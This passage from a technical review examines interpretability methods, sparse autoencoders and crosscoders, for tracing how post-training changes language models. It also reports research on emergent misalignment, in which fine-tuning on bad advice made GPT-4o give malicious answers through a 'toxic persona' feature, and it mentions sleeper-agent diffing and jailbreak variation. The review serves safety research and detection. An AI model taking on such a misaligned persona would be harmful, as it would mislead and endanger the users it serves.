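The base dictionaries were also about 9 points worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models and conversations. Those chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training data (0.5 billion tokens), so the difference might have been larger with equal training. The deepest layers tested were about three quarters of the way through the models, so the results don't show whether the split would hold near the output, where Wang and colleagues found that transfer failed in a diffusion model.

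Extreme tokens are probably not a serious problem for the Gemma and Llama results, because Galichin and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that similar exclusions lowered the share of activation variance along the most dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 77% to 15% in Gemma 2 2B.

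Qwen2.5 was the exception to the main result, as its base dictionaries showed almost no loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining, which would make both conversations and the chat model more similar to what the dictionary was trained on. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

There is another possible explanation, which neither paper considers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that 99.7% of the variance still lay along one direction after excluding the first position and special tokens. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The FVU is then a weighted average:

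FVU = w · FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

With w at 0.997, even a rise of 5 points in the error on everything else would add less than 0.02 points to the total. The paper's own dictionaries for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dictionaries trained by Galichin and colleagues also rebuilt the dominant direction well, the FVU would have stayed almost constant regardless of the error in other directions. Removing the dominant direction and measuring the error again in each setting would show whether Qwen2.5 is really an exception.

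### What a gap reveals about a training stage

To use reconstruction gaps to study a particular stage, such as DPO, a researcher would run the same transcripts through the checkpoints before and after it, leave out the same tokens, and subtract:

gap for the stage = FVU(checkpoint after, text T) − FVU(checkpoint before, text T)

Keeping T the same is important because the text would change along with the model if each checkpoint wrote its own replies. Kissane and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues compared only base models with finished chat models, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from each training stage.

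A positive result would mean that during this stage, activations moved to where the base dictionary represents them less well, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned something new. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Gemma Scope dictionaries to copies of Gemma 2 2B that had been pruned, meaning that some of their weights were set to zero. Pruning the smallest 30% of weights raised the FVU from 0.267 to 0.369. That increase of about 10 points is several times the 2 to 3 that Galichin and colleagues measured for post-training, even though pruning doesn't teach a model anything. Pruning the same share of weights with a method called Wanda raised the FVU only to 0.283, so the size of a gap also depends on how the weights were changed.

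A result near zero also wouldn't show that the stage had changed nothing important. The stage may have made existing features fire in new situations, which doesn't necessarily add error. Small differences in loss are even weaker evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with some components frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on the language model's loss, so a dictionary can preserve the model's predictions without having learned meaningful features.

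A rare change can also have little effect on the average FVU, just as it can on the average loss. Suppose a training stage creates a new behavior that involves one token in a thousand, and the FVU on those tokens rises from 25% to 100%. If those tokens have typical variance, the overall FVU rises by 0.075 percentage points, which would be very hard to notice beside the 5 points that a change of text can add. Extreme tokens are about as rare, but they can move the average by dozens of points because their activations are much larger.

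In the refusal experiment, a small average difference had a large practical effect. The Pile dictionary explained about 6 percentage points less of the variance on conversations than the LMSYS dictionary, but it had no good feature for refusal. A researcher looking for a rare change would learn more from listing the tokens where the error rose most between two checkpoints, and reading the text around them, than from the average.

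## Whether post-training adds features or changes when old ones fire

When a base dictionary works on a chat model, post-training may have kept the model's existing features and changed only when they fire, or it may have added features that the dictionary can't represent but that are too rare or too weak to noticeably worsen the average score. Someone searching for an unintended behavior needs to know which. If post-training reuses old features, the base dictionary already contains the relevant ones, and the task is to find those that fire in new places. If it adds features, the dictionary may lack one for the behavior.

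"New" has to be defined carefully, because any direction can be written as a sum of enough other directions. One workable definition is that a feature is old if its direction already appears in the base model's activations on some kind of text and later layers respond to it, and new if its direction appears only after post-training.

### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that post-training reuses existing features but systematically changes when and how strongly they fire, which they call feature drift. They think the usual explanation for why base-model sparse autoencoders transfer to chat models, that the two models' activations are similar, is incomplete, and they tested it on tokens where the activations are dissimilar.

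They ran 10 million tokens of pretraining text through the base and chat versions of their six models. At each of three depths, they kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For the median model, these were 13.0% of tokens in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle one and 12.7% in the late one. Even at a cosine of 0.9, two vectors of the same length are about 45% of that length apart, because the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cosine) times their squared length.

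On these tokens, they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

explained ratio = mean ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / mean ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

The intersection ratio measures how many active features the two models share on the same token:

intersection ratio = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

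The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A dictionary that reconstructed every chat activation as the matching base activation would score 1, so the base dictionary captures much of how the chat model differs. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. These dictionaries always activate 100 features, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model represents these tokens with existing features, but different ones from those the base model uses.

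The explained ratio is compatible with more new features than this conclusion suggests. At 0.5, the remaining squared error is half as large as the whole shift between the models. The dictionary would make some of that error on the base model too, but the rest could come from a direction the dictionary lacks. The text is also poorly suited to finding new features, since web pages seldom require a model to refuse a request or follow an instruction.

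The low intersection ratio is hard to judge without knowing how much a random change of the same size in the activations would alter the set of active features, which Galichin and colleagues don't report. They chose these tokens because the activations differed, so some of the active features were bound to differ too.

### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Their second test concerns refusal, which post-training clearly strengthens. They computed the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model at layer 15, using the difference in means described in the previous section, and tried to rebuild it from the features of a dictionary trained on the base model.

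They made two lists of features. For the first, they ran the chat model on harmful and harmless instructions and took the features whose average activation was highest on harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. For the second, they did the same with the base model. For each list, they then found the non-negative combination of decoder directions that best fit the chat model's refusal direction.

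| Number of features | Cosine with refusal direction, features chosen on base model | Cosine with refusal direction, features chosen on chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 features appeared in both lists of 64. Most of the features that respond to harmful instructions in the chat model are therefore different from those that respond to them in the base model, as feature drift predicts.

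Galichin and colleagues also intervened on the chat model while it generated answers. Removing the direction built from the 64 chat-chosen features weakened refusals about as much as removing the true refusal direction. Adding the direction built from the chat-chosen features made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The direction built from the base-chosen features had a much weaker effect when removed and almost none when added.

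So a combination of old directions can control refusal in the chat model, but it is less certain that the chat model itself builds refusal out of them. A cosine of 0.51 means that the combination accounts for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The fit also used the true direction as its target, so the combination may work only because it was made to overlap with that direction. We also can't say that the chat model has put an old concept to a new use, because Galichin and colleagues don't describe what the 64 features respond to in ordinary text.

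The two lists may also differ partly because the prompts were formatted differently. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, and the features came from the template's last token. The base model received the instruction followed by a line break, and the features came from the line break. Running the base model on the chat template as well would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

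In the earlier comparison of training text, a dictionary trained on Qwen's base model using conversations rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using the Pile. This supports reusing base-model dictionaries, since it suggests that something close to the refusal direction is already present when the base model reads conversations. But it also suggests that Galichin and colleagues used an unsuitable dictionary. Theirs was trained on pretraining text, so it may have needed 64 features only because it had never learned a good one for refusal.

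### Persona features in GPT-4o

The most convincing case for reuse comes from OpenAI and involves a much larger model. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, when fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each field. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

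To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They used pretraining data because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pretraining. They then froze the SAE and applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

To find features that control misalignment, Wang and colleagues ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, averaging over nine misaligned models, and then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment.

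The strongest of these ten features had ranked tenth in the first step. In pretraining text, it fires mostly on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

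This feature nearly meets the definition of an old feature given above. Its direction comes from a dictionary trained with no exposure to the harmful fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining text activates it, and the later layers of GPT-4o respond to it before any harmful fine-tuning. It also plausibly explains how narrow training produces broad misbehavior. Pretraining taught the model to write as many kinds of character, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character makes bad car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens the character and makes its other behaviors more likely too.

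Two further results fit this account. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on correct code for only 35 steps removed nearly all of the misalignment, which would be surprising if the model had built an elaborate new mechanism. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature already fired more although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, so a change in when an old feature fires can be detected before misaligned behavior appears.

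The study does not rule out that the harmful fine-tuning added new features. The frozen dictionary could return only features it already had, and steering with a single feature never reproduced the mix of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was easy, because they knew the behavior, had prompts that reliably produced it, and fine-tuned only briefly. They partly relaxed the first two conditions by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But they warn that longer fine-tuning may change a model's representations enough to require other tools, such as crosscoders, and ordinary post-training is longer and broader than anything they tested.

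*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems and compared its feature activations before and after, using one fixed dictionary. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Zeroing the most changed features quickly destroyed the model's performance on mathematics, while zeroing random features did not.

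Zhang and colleagues then put worked solutions from the same dataset in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning it. Of the 100 features that this shifted most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning had shifted most. A dictionary has tens of thousands of features or more, so chance would produce almost no overlap. A few examples in the prompt could therefore reproduce much of fine-tuning's effect on the known features. As with GPT-4o, though, a fixed dictionary can't reveal changes outside its own features, and the model had already been post-trained.

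### Small shifts that switch features on and off

A change in which features fire does not always mean that the model uses its features differently. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that fine-tuning affected activations and features very differently. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling used 50. Chopra then ran each copy on held-out examples and compared its activations and features with those of the original model at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

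The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.960 with the original ones throughout. The lists of feature activations, from a dictionary with about 262,000 features, changed much more:

| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
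| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

These are the values at the end of training. For sentence inference, the paper's table lists 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557 for the three layers, but its introduction lists 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though both sets show the same pattern.

Chopra calls the starting point the base model, but it is Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. The dictionary was also made for that version. The results therefore describe what further fine-tuning does to a chat model and don't measure how turning a base model into a chat model changes it.

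Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a substantial change in meaning. However, two properties of the measurements could produce much the same contrast even if meaning changed little.

A high cosine between raw activations can hide a large change. At 0.96, two vectors of equal length are still about 28% of their length apart. And if all activations share a large constant component, that component raises the cosine between any two of them. Let m be its share of the squared length, and let c be the cosine between the parts that vary. Then

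raw cosine = m + (1 − m) · c

If m were 0.9, a raw cosine of 0.96 would mean that the varying parts had a cosine of only 0.6. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset before computing its scores, so the features mostly describe the varying part, and we would expect a feature cosine of about 0.557. Chopra doesn't report m for these activations, but subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would show whether this explains the gap between the two cosines.

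The other property is the threshold, which Chopra's JumpReLU dictionaries learn separately for each feature. As an invented example, suppose every threshold is 10. Ten features score 10.1 and are active, while ten others score 9.9 and are inactive. If fine-tuning lowers the first ten scores by 0.2 and raises the second ten by 0.2, the first ten features become inactive and the second ten become active. The overlap and the cosine between the activations before and after fine-tuning both fall to zero, although each score changed by only about 2%.

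Not all real features are this close to their thresholds, and the strongest ones, which contribute most to a cosine, are usually well above them. Threshold effects should therefore matter more for a ratio like the one Galichin and colleagues use, which counts weak and strong features equally. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold, but a slight change can still replace the 100th strongest feature with the 101st. The tokens in their study had changed substantially, so tiny shifts can't explain the whole result, but an unknown part of the turnover in active features may be meaningless.

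A simple control would be to add a random vector, as long as the shift from fine-tuning, to the original model's activations and count how many features switch. If fine-tuning switched no more features than the random vector, low overlap would not be evidence of new use. Chopra ran a related test, pushing activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them and counting the features that switched, but compared those directions only with each other and not with random ones.

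Chopra also concluded from that test that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most. The evidence is 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The procedure looked up ten switched features for each direction it flagged as unusual, so these totals represent three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. They are a poor measure of how many features the training affected at each depth. The claim that fine-tuning disrupts features for computer code even when the task involves no code also rests on small numbers. For sentence inference at layer 22, four of the ten switched features were for code.

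### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

The main evidence for new features comes from crosscoders, which give each feature a shared activation but a separate direction for each model. Researchers call a feature chat-only if its base-model direction has almost no length. Early work suggested that these features were concepts that post-training introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features are by-products of the way the crosscoder was trained. The original version uses an L1 penalty, which for each feature is

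λ · f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the shared activation. This penalty can make a feature look chat-only in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a concept that is present in the base model's activations with strength s. The crosscoder chooses how much of it to rebuild, g, by balancing the squared error against the penalty. In the simplest case, it minimizes

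(s − g)² + λg

which gives g = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. Suppose λ is 2 and the concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds 4 units of it for the chat model and none for the base model. The feature then looks chat-only, although post-training only made an existing concept stronger.

The other is latent decoupling. When both models represent a concept in the same way, the crosscoder can use either one shared feature or a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together. If the directions have the same length, the L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that point in exactly the same direction.

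To detect both problems, they measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. They took the feature's chat direction and its activations, and found the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − x_base‖²

They did the same for the chat model and divided β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error showed which problem was responsible. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the error for the base model, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

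They trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at the middle layer and with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and doesn't penalize the length of a direction. Splitting a shared concept into two features would use up two of those activations, so training favors keeping it as one. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. The team saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

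The features that remained were easy to interpret. Several represented different reasons for refusal, such as harmful instructions and stereotypes. Others represented false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, and requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% fired mainly on chat template markers.

These features also affected the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Over the first nine tokens scored in each reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. Using every feature in the crosscoder closed 78%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the chat model's activations that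 the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the behavioral difference than its features did. A large part of what post-training changed is therefore missing from the crosscoder too.

### Why the corrected features may still be old

If a feature passes the test, its direction is mostly absent from the base model on the tokens where the feature fires, but the direction may still be present on other tokens. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different tokens.

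The cause is that each crosscoder feature has a single activation shared by both models. Suppose the base model has a direction for apology that it uses when characters in a story apologize, and post-training makes the chat model use the same direction when it receives a harmful request. On the harmful request, the direction is present in the chat model and absent in the base model. A shared activation can't represent both, so the crosscoder needs a separate feature for harmful requests, with a length close to zero for the base model. This feature appears chat-only even though the base model already had the direction. It would also pass the test, which compares the models only on the tokens where the feature fires.

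Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data. They gave two simulated models the same features and varied only how often each feature fired in both models at once. Shared features that rarely fired in both at once appeared exclusive to one model. They suggest that this may partly explain why, in their comparisons of real models, the crosscoder finds nearly as many features exclusive to the pretrained model as to the fine-tuned one. There is little reason to expect fine-tuning to delete old concepts at the rate that it adds new ones, but a change in when a concept fires would produce one apparently exclusive feature for each model.

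Some newer crosscoders can't show whether post-training adds features or changes when old ones fire, because they reserve part of the dictionary for each model in advance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) explains that Dedicated Feature Crosscoders restrict each model to its own part of the dictionary during training. Because the designer decides which features go in the chat model's part, the number of features there doesn't measure how much post-training added. Those features may still be useful for steering.

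A frozen base dictionary can represent a new direction only as a mixture of old features, which would look like feature drift. Any part of the direction that the mixture misses ends up in the reconstruction error, so the error is the place to look for new directions.

In the refusal case, the part of the refusal direction that the dictionary does not capture is r − r̂, in the notation of the previous section. If it is small, the old features are enough to represent refusal. If it is large, post-training may have added a new feature, or the base model may already use a direction that the dictionary never learned.

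Deciding between them requires testing the base model. One check is to run it on a wide range of text, including conversations in the chat template, and see whether its activations ever vary strongly along the missing direction. If they do, reading the text where this happens would show what the direction originally represented. Another check is to steer the model as it was before fine-tuning, as *Delta-Crosscoder* does in its evaluation to test whether a capability was already latent. If steering works, the earlier model's later layers can respond to the direction, but the model may never have used it without steering, so the two checks are most informative together.

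The toxic persona feature has come closest to passing both tests, since it fires on ordinary pretraining text and steers GPT-4o without any harmful fine-tuning. None of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B has been given these tests. Those that fire on template markers would be the best to test first, because a base model has had little reason to learn what the markers mean. The markers also seem to matter a great deal. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at template markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as when they used the more chat-specific half of the features.

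## Whether a shift exceeds run-to-run variation

Most of the comparisons so far use a base model and a single post-trained version of it. But post-training is partly random. The random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights, and small rounding differences in the hardware can make two runs diverge. Running the same recipe again would produce a slightly different chat model, and some of the features that changed the first time might not change again. With only one run, a researcher can't tell which changes the recipe reliably causes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeats a published post-training recipe with different seeds, and its title indicates that the differences can also affect safety.

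### Measuring the variation between reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured run-to-run variation for Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the model on function calling, which means answering requests with correctly formatted calls to software tools. Some runs used SFT, some used DPO and some used GRPO, an RL method that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The main SFT and DPO runs trained only small sets of added weights (LoRA).

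They applied the same two base dictionaries from Qwen-Scope to every checkpoint, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, each with 32,768 features and 50 active at a time. For each checkpoint, they built a graph of which features fire together:

1. Run 500 passages from the Pile through the model and record the active features on the last token of each.
2. For each pair of a layer 14 feature and a layer 22 feature, multiply the two activations and average the product over the passages, counting only the 2,000 largest products in each passage.
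3. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. These are the edges of the graph.

The distance between two graphs is the share of their combined edges that appear in only one of them:

distance = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

Chen and colleagues measured the distance from the base model to each run and between every two runs of the same recipe. At a distance of 0.06, about 310 of the 10,000 edges differ. The rerun band is the range of distances between runs. A run is outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two runs are from each other.

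| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
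| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaces about 300 edges, but two SFT runs differ by about 185. Someone with a single run would have attributed all 300 to SFT. Still, the shift is clearly larger than the variation between reruns, and it reappeared on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of dictionaries. When Chen and colleagues later increased the SFT runs on Qwen to 20, all were outside the band.

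SFT runs that updated all of the model's weights were 0.308 to 0.319 from the base model and 0.095 to 0.126 from each other. The LoRA shift of about 0.06 would be well within that run-to-run variation, so the variation measured for one training recipe can't be used to judge a shift produced by another.

The SFT shift also exceeded the variation between reruns on two measures that compare raw activations without a dictionary, so it doesn't depend on learned features. The layer 22 dictionary left 5.9% of the variance unexplained both before and after SFT, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown the shift.

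DPO is harder to judge because its distances from the base model fall on both sides of the upper edge of its band. Chen and colleagues first reported that longer training pushed more runs outside the band (0, 2 and 4 of the 4 runs at the three lengths). They withdrew that claim after finding that they had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the run graphs on others. Rebuilding the unchanged base model's graph on a newer GPU moved it by 0.037, about as far as retraining the model with a new seed. In the table, which uses only graphs built on one type of GPU, the DPO counts no longer rise with training length.

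### What four reruns can establish

For one of the SFT runs on Qwen, the distance from the base model is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Chen and colleagues use this figure only to describe the size of the gap. The estimate of run-to-run variation comes from four runs, so the figure supports a much weaker claim than the near certainty it may seem to imply.

To see why, suppose that post-training moves the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base model is in effect one more run. With k runs, there are then k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if it is farther from every other checkpoint than any of the others are from each other. Only one checkpoint can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third checkpoint C, A would have to be farther from C than B is, and B would have to be farther from C than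 A is. Each checkpoint has the same chance of being the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base model is

p ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

With k = 4, this limit is 1/5. A result with all four runs outside the band could therefore occur up to 20% of the time under this assumption, however large the gap. The four runs give six pairwise distances, but these don't lower the limit because they all come from the same four runs. Reaching the conventional 5% level takes at least 19 runs, and the 20 SFT runs lower the limit to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

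Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, because the base model is the starting point for every run and not really another run. Their case for SFT therefore also relies on the size of the shift and the Llama replication.

A comparison between two recipes needs fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the base model than all four DPO runs. If the recipes didn't differ, the chance of complete separation in either direction would be at most 1/35, because only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them completely. But the DPO recipe used different data and a tenth of the SFT learning rate, so the result doesn't show that preference optimization inherently changes a model less.

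### Why a result inside the band doesn't mean no change

GRPO raised the model's accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, yet the activation shifts in all five GRPO runs that could be checked were within the band of run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues measured activations on general text, where a change specific to function calling might not show up.

In the same measurement on function-calling prompts, the distances between reruns varied at least 25 times as much, and even the SFT shift could not be distinguished from run-to-run variation. This result therefore provides little evidence for or against a GRPO shift. The GRPO band is also too wide, because its runs differed in length and one used a modified reward.

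A change that every run shares can still fall within the run-to-run band. Suppose every run replaces the same s edges, plus n edges of its own. Each run then differs from the base model by s + n edges, and two runs differ from each other by 2n, so a run falls outside the band only if s is greater than n. For GRPO, both distances are roughly 190 edges, which would be consistent with a shared change of about 95 edges.

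Equal distances would also fit no shared change. The GPU result shows that rounding alone can replace about 185 edges, presumably because many edges are close to the cutoff for the top 10,000. If the base model's graph contains as much of this noise as the others, we would expect equal distances when s is zero. The band can't distinguish these cases, so Chen and colleagues call a result inside it a non-detection. Listing the edges that change in every run would be a more direct way to look for a shared change.

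### Public checkpoints without reruns

Developers rarely release several runs of the same recipe. Chen and colleagues examined Tulu 3, a public series of models that trains Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RL. They had one SFT checkpoint and one DPO checkpoint. SFT moved the graph by 0.331, and DPO moved it by another 0.204. RL moved it by 0.042 in one model and 0.094 in another, both trained from the DPO checkpoint.

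The only available reference is the distance between those two RL models, 0.097. The SFT and DPO shifts are much larger than this, while one RL shift is slightly smaller and the other is less than half as large. But the two RL models used different algorithms and recipes, so their distance doesn't measure how much RL reruns vary, let alone SFT or DPO reruns. Even if the two RL models were true reruns, two runs could not bring the limit on p below 1/3.

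Chen and colleagues looked for a second public DPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint and found none. They estimated that repeating DPO two or three times would take tens of GPU-hours on multi-GPU machines, more than their estimate of roughly 35 GPU-hours for all their own results. In the Tulu 3 figures, SFT and DPO appear to account for most of the shift, but how much each stage varies between runs is unknown.

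### A reproducible shift may not be a new mechanism

Two features can fire together less often without any change in how one affects the other. Chen and colleagues found an example in the edges that SFT removed, most of which led to a single layer 22 feature that fires on numbers, whitespace and markup. When they removed the contributions of the layer 14 features that had lost the most edge weight, the layer 22 feature's activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so the causal influence of those layer 14 features had not weakened.

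They also ran a broader test, with the analysis fixed in advance. They took two groups of layer 14 features, those with edges only in the SFT graph and those with edges only in the base graph. On 4,816 new prompts, they replaced each group's contributions with those from a different prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

The SFT-only features mattered. In the SFT model, replacing them had 12 times the average effect of replacing random features that fired about as often, or 3.5 times by the median. To support a changed mechanism, though, these features should matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the base-only features. Write E(model, features) for the average effect. The test was whether

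[E(SFT, SFT-only) − E(SFT, base-only)] − [E(base, SFT-only) − E(base, base-only)]

was positive. It was slightly negative for graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges. For graphs of 2,000 edges, the base-only features had less effect than random ones, so the comparison could not be interpreted. SFT therefore caused a reproducible shift in which features fire together, but the test did not show that it gave the model a new way of computing its answers.

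### Noise in feature rotation

Chen and colleagues kept the dictionary frozen and measured co-activation, so their bands don't apply directly to stage-wise diffing, which measures how far features rotate. Bricken and colleagues report no reruns of either the sleeper-agent training or the dictionary fine-tuning. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025), the small replication described earlier, reports none either. No rerun band for feature rotation has turned up in other work, though one may exist.

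Stage-wise diffing avoids one large source of noise by starting every version from the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict test that counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder both pair it with the same feature in the other dictionary, with similarities above 0.7. Two separately trained dictionaries would differ greatly by this test even if the language model had not changed.

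It doesn't remove the noise that fine-tuning the dictionary introduces. The order of the text affects each update, and a feature that hadn't settled during the original training may keep rotating regardless of which model the dictionary is applied to, as the recurring feature in the sleeper-agent experiments seemed to do. Changing the training settings can also shift features, so Soligo and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning to avoid large, unnecessary changes.

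Stage-wise diffing already provides a rough check on this noise, because its two paths end in separate dictionaries for the same model and data. Soligo and colleagues found that some features responded to different tokens in the two dictionaries. Computing the cosine between a feature's two final directions requires no further training, and a low value suggests that the feature's rotation depends on the path. This comparison can't replace reruns, because both dictionaries describe the same post-trained model.

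The noise checks in related work leave the same gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports no false discoveries when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is a useful test of the method, but identical copies contain no variation between training runs. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares twelve models with planted quirks against a noise floor for SAE-based diffing. Only one of the twelve exceeded it on general prompts. On prompts related to the quirk, all five models with a quirk about military submarines exceeded it, so whether a real change rises above the noise floor can depend on the choice of text.

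A further problem is general drift, the rotation of the whole representation described earlier. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows an extreme case with copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. A dictionary made for one copy failed on another, but once the activations were rotated to match, its explained variance came within 0.025 of its value on the original model. Even before the rotation, the decoder directions of separately trained dictionaries looked well matched, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. A high decoder cosine is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary still works.

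### A control for rotation

A suitable control would repeat the post-training and fine-tune the same starting dictionary for each run. The data-first path is the simplest place to begin, because the dictionary at D comes from the base model and is the same for every run. Let d₀ be a feature's direction at D, and let d₁ and d₂ be its directions after fine-tuning on two post-training runs. Suppose both have cosine c with d₀. Each can then be written as

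d₁ = c d₀ + √(1 − c²) u₁

d₂ = c d₀ + √(1 − c²) u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which the feature turned. The agreement between the runs is

u₁ · u₂ = (cos(d₁, d₂) − c²) / (1 − c²)

If c is 0.7 and the two final directions have a cosine of 0.49, the agreement is zero, meaning that the feature turned equally far in both runs but in unrelated directions. If their cosine is 0.90, the agreement is 0.80, and most of the rotation is reproducible. The original method would give the feature the same score in both cases.

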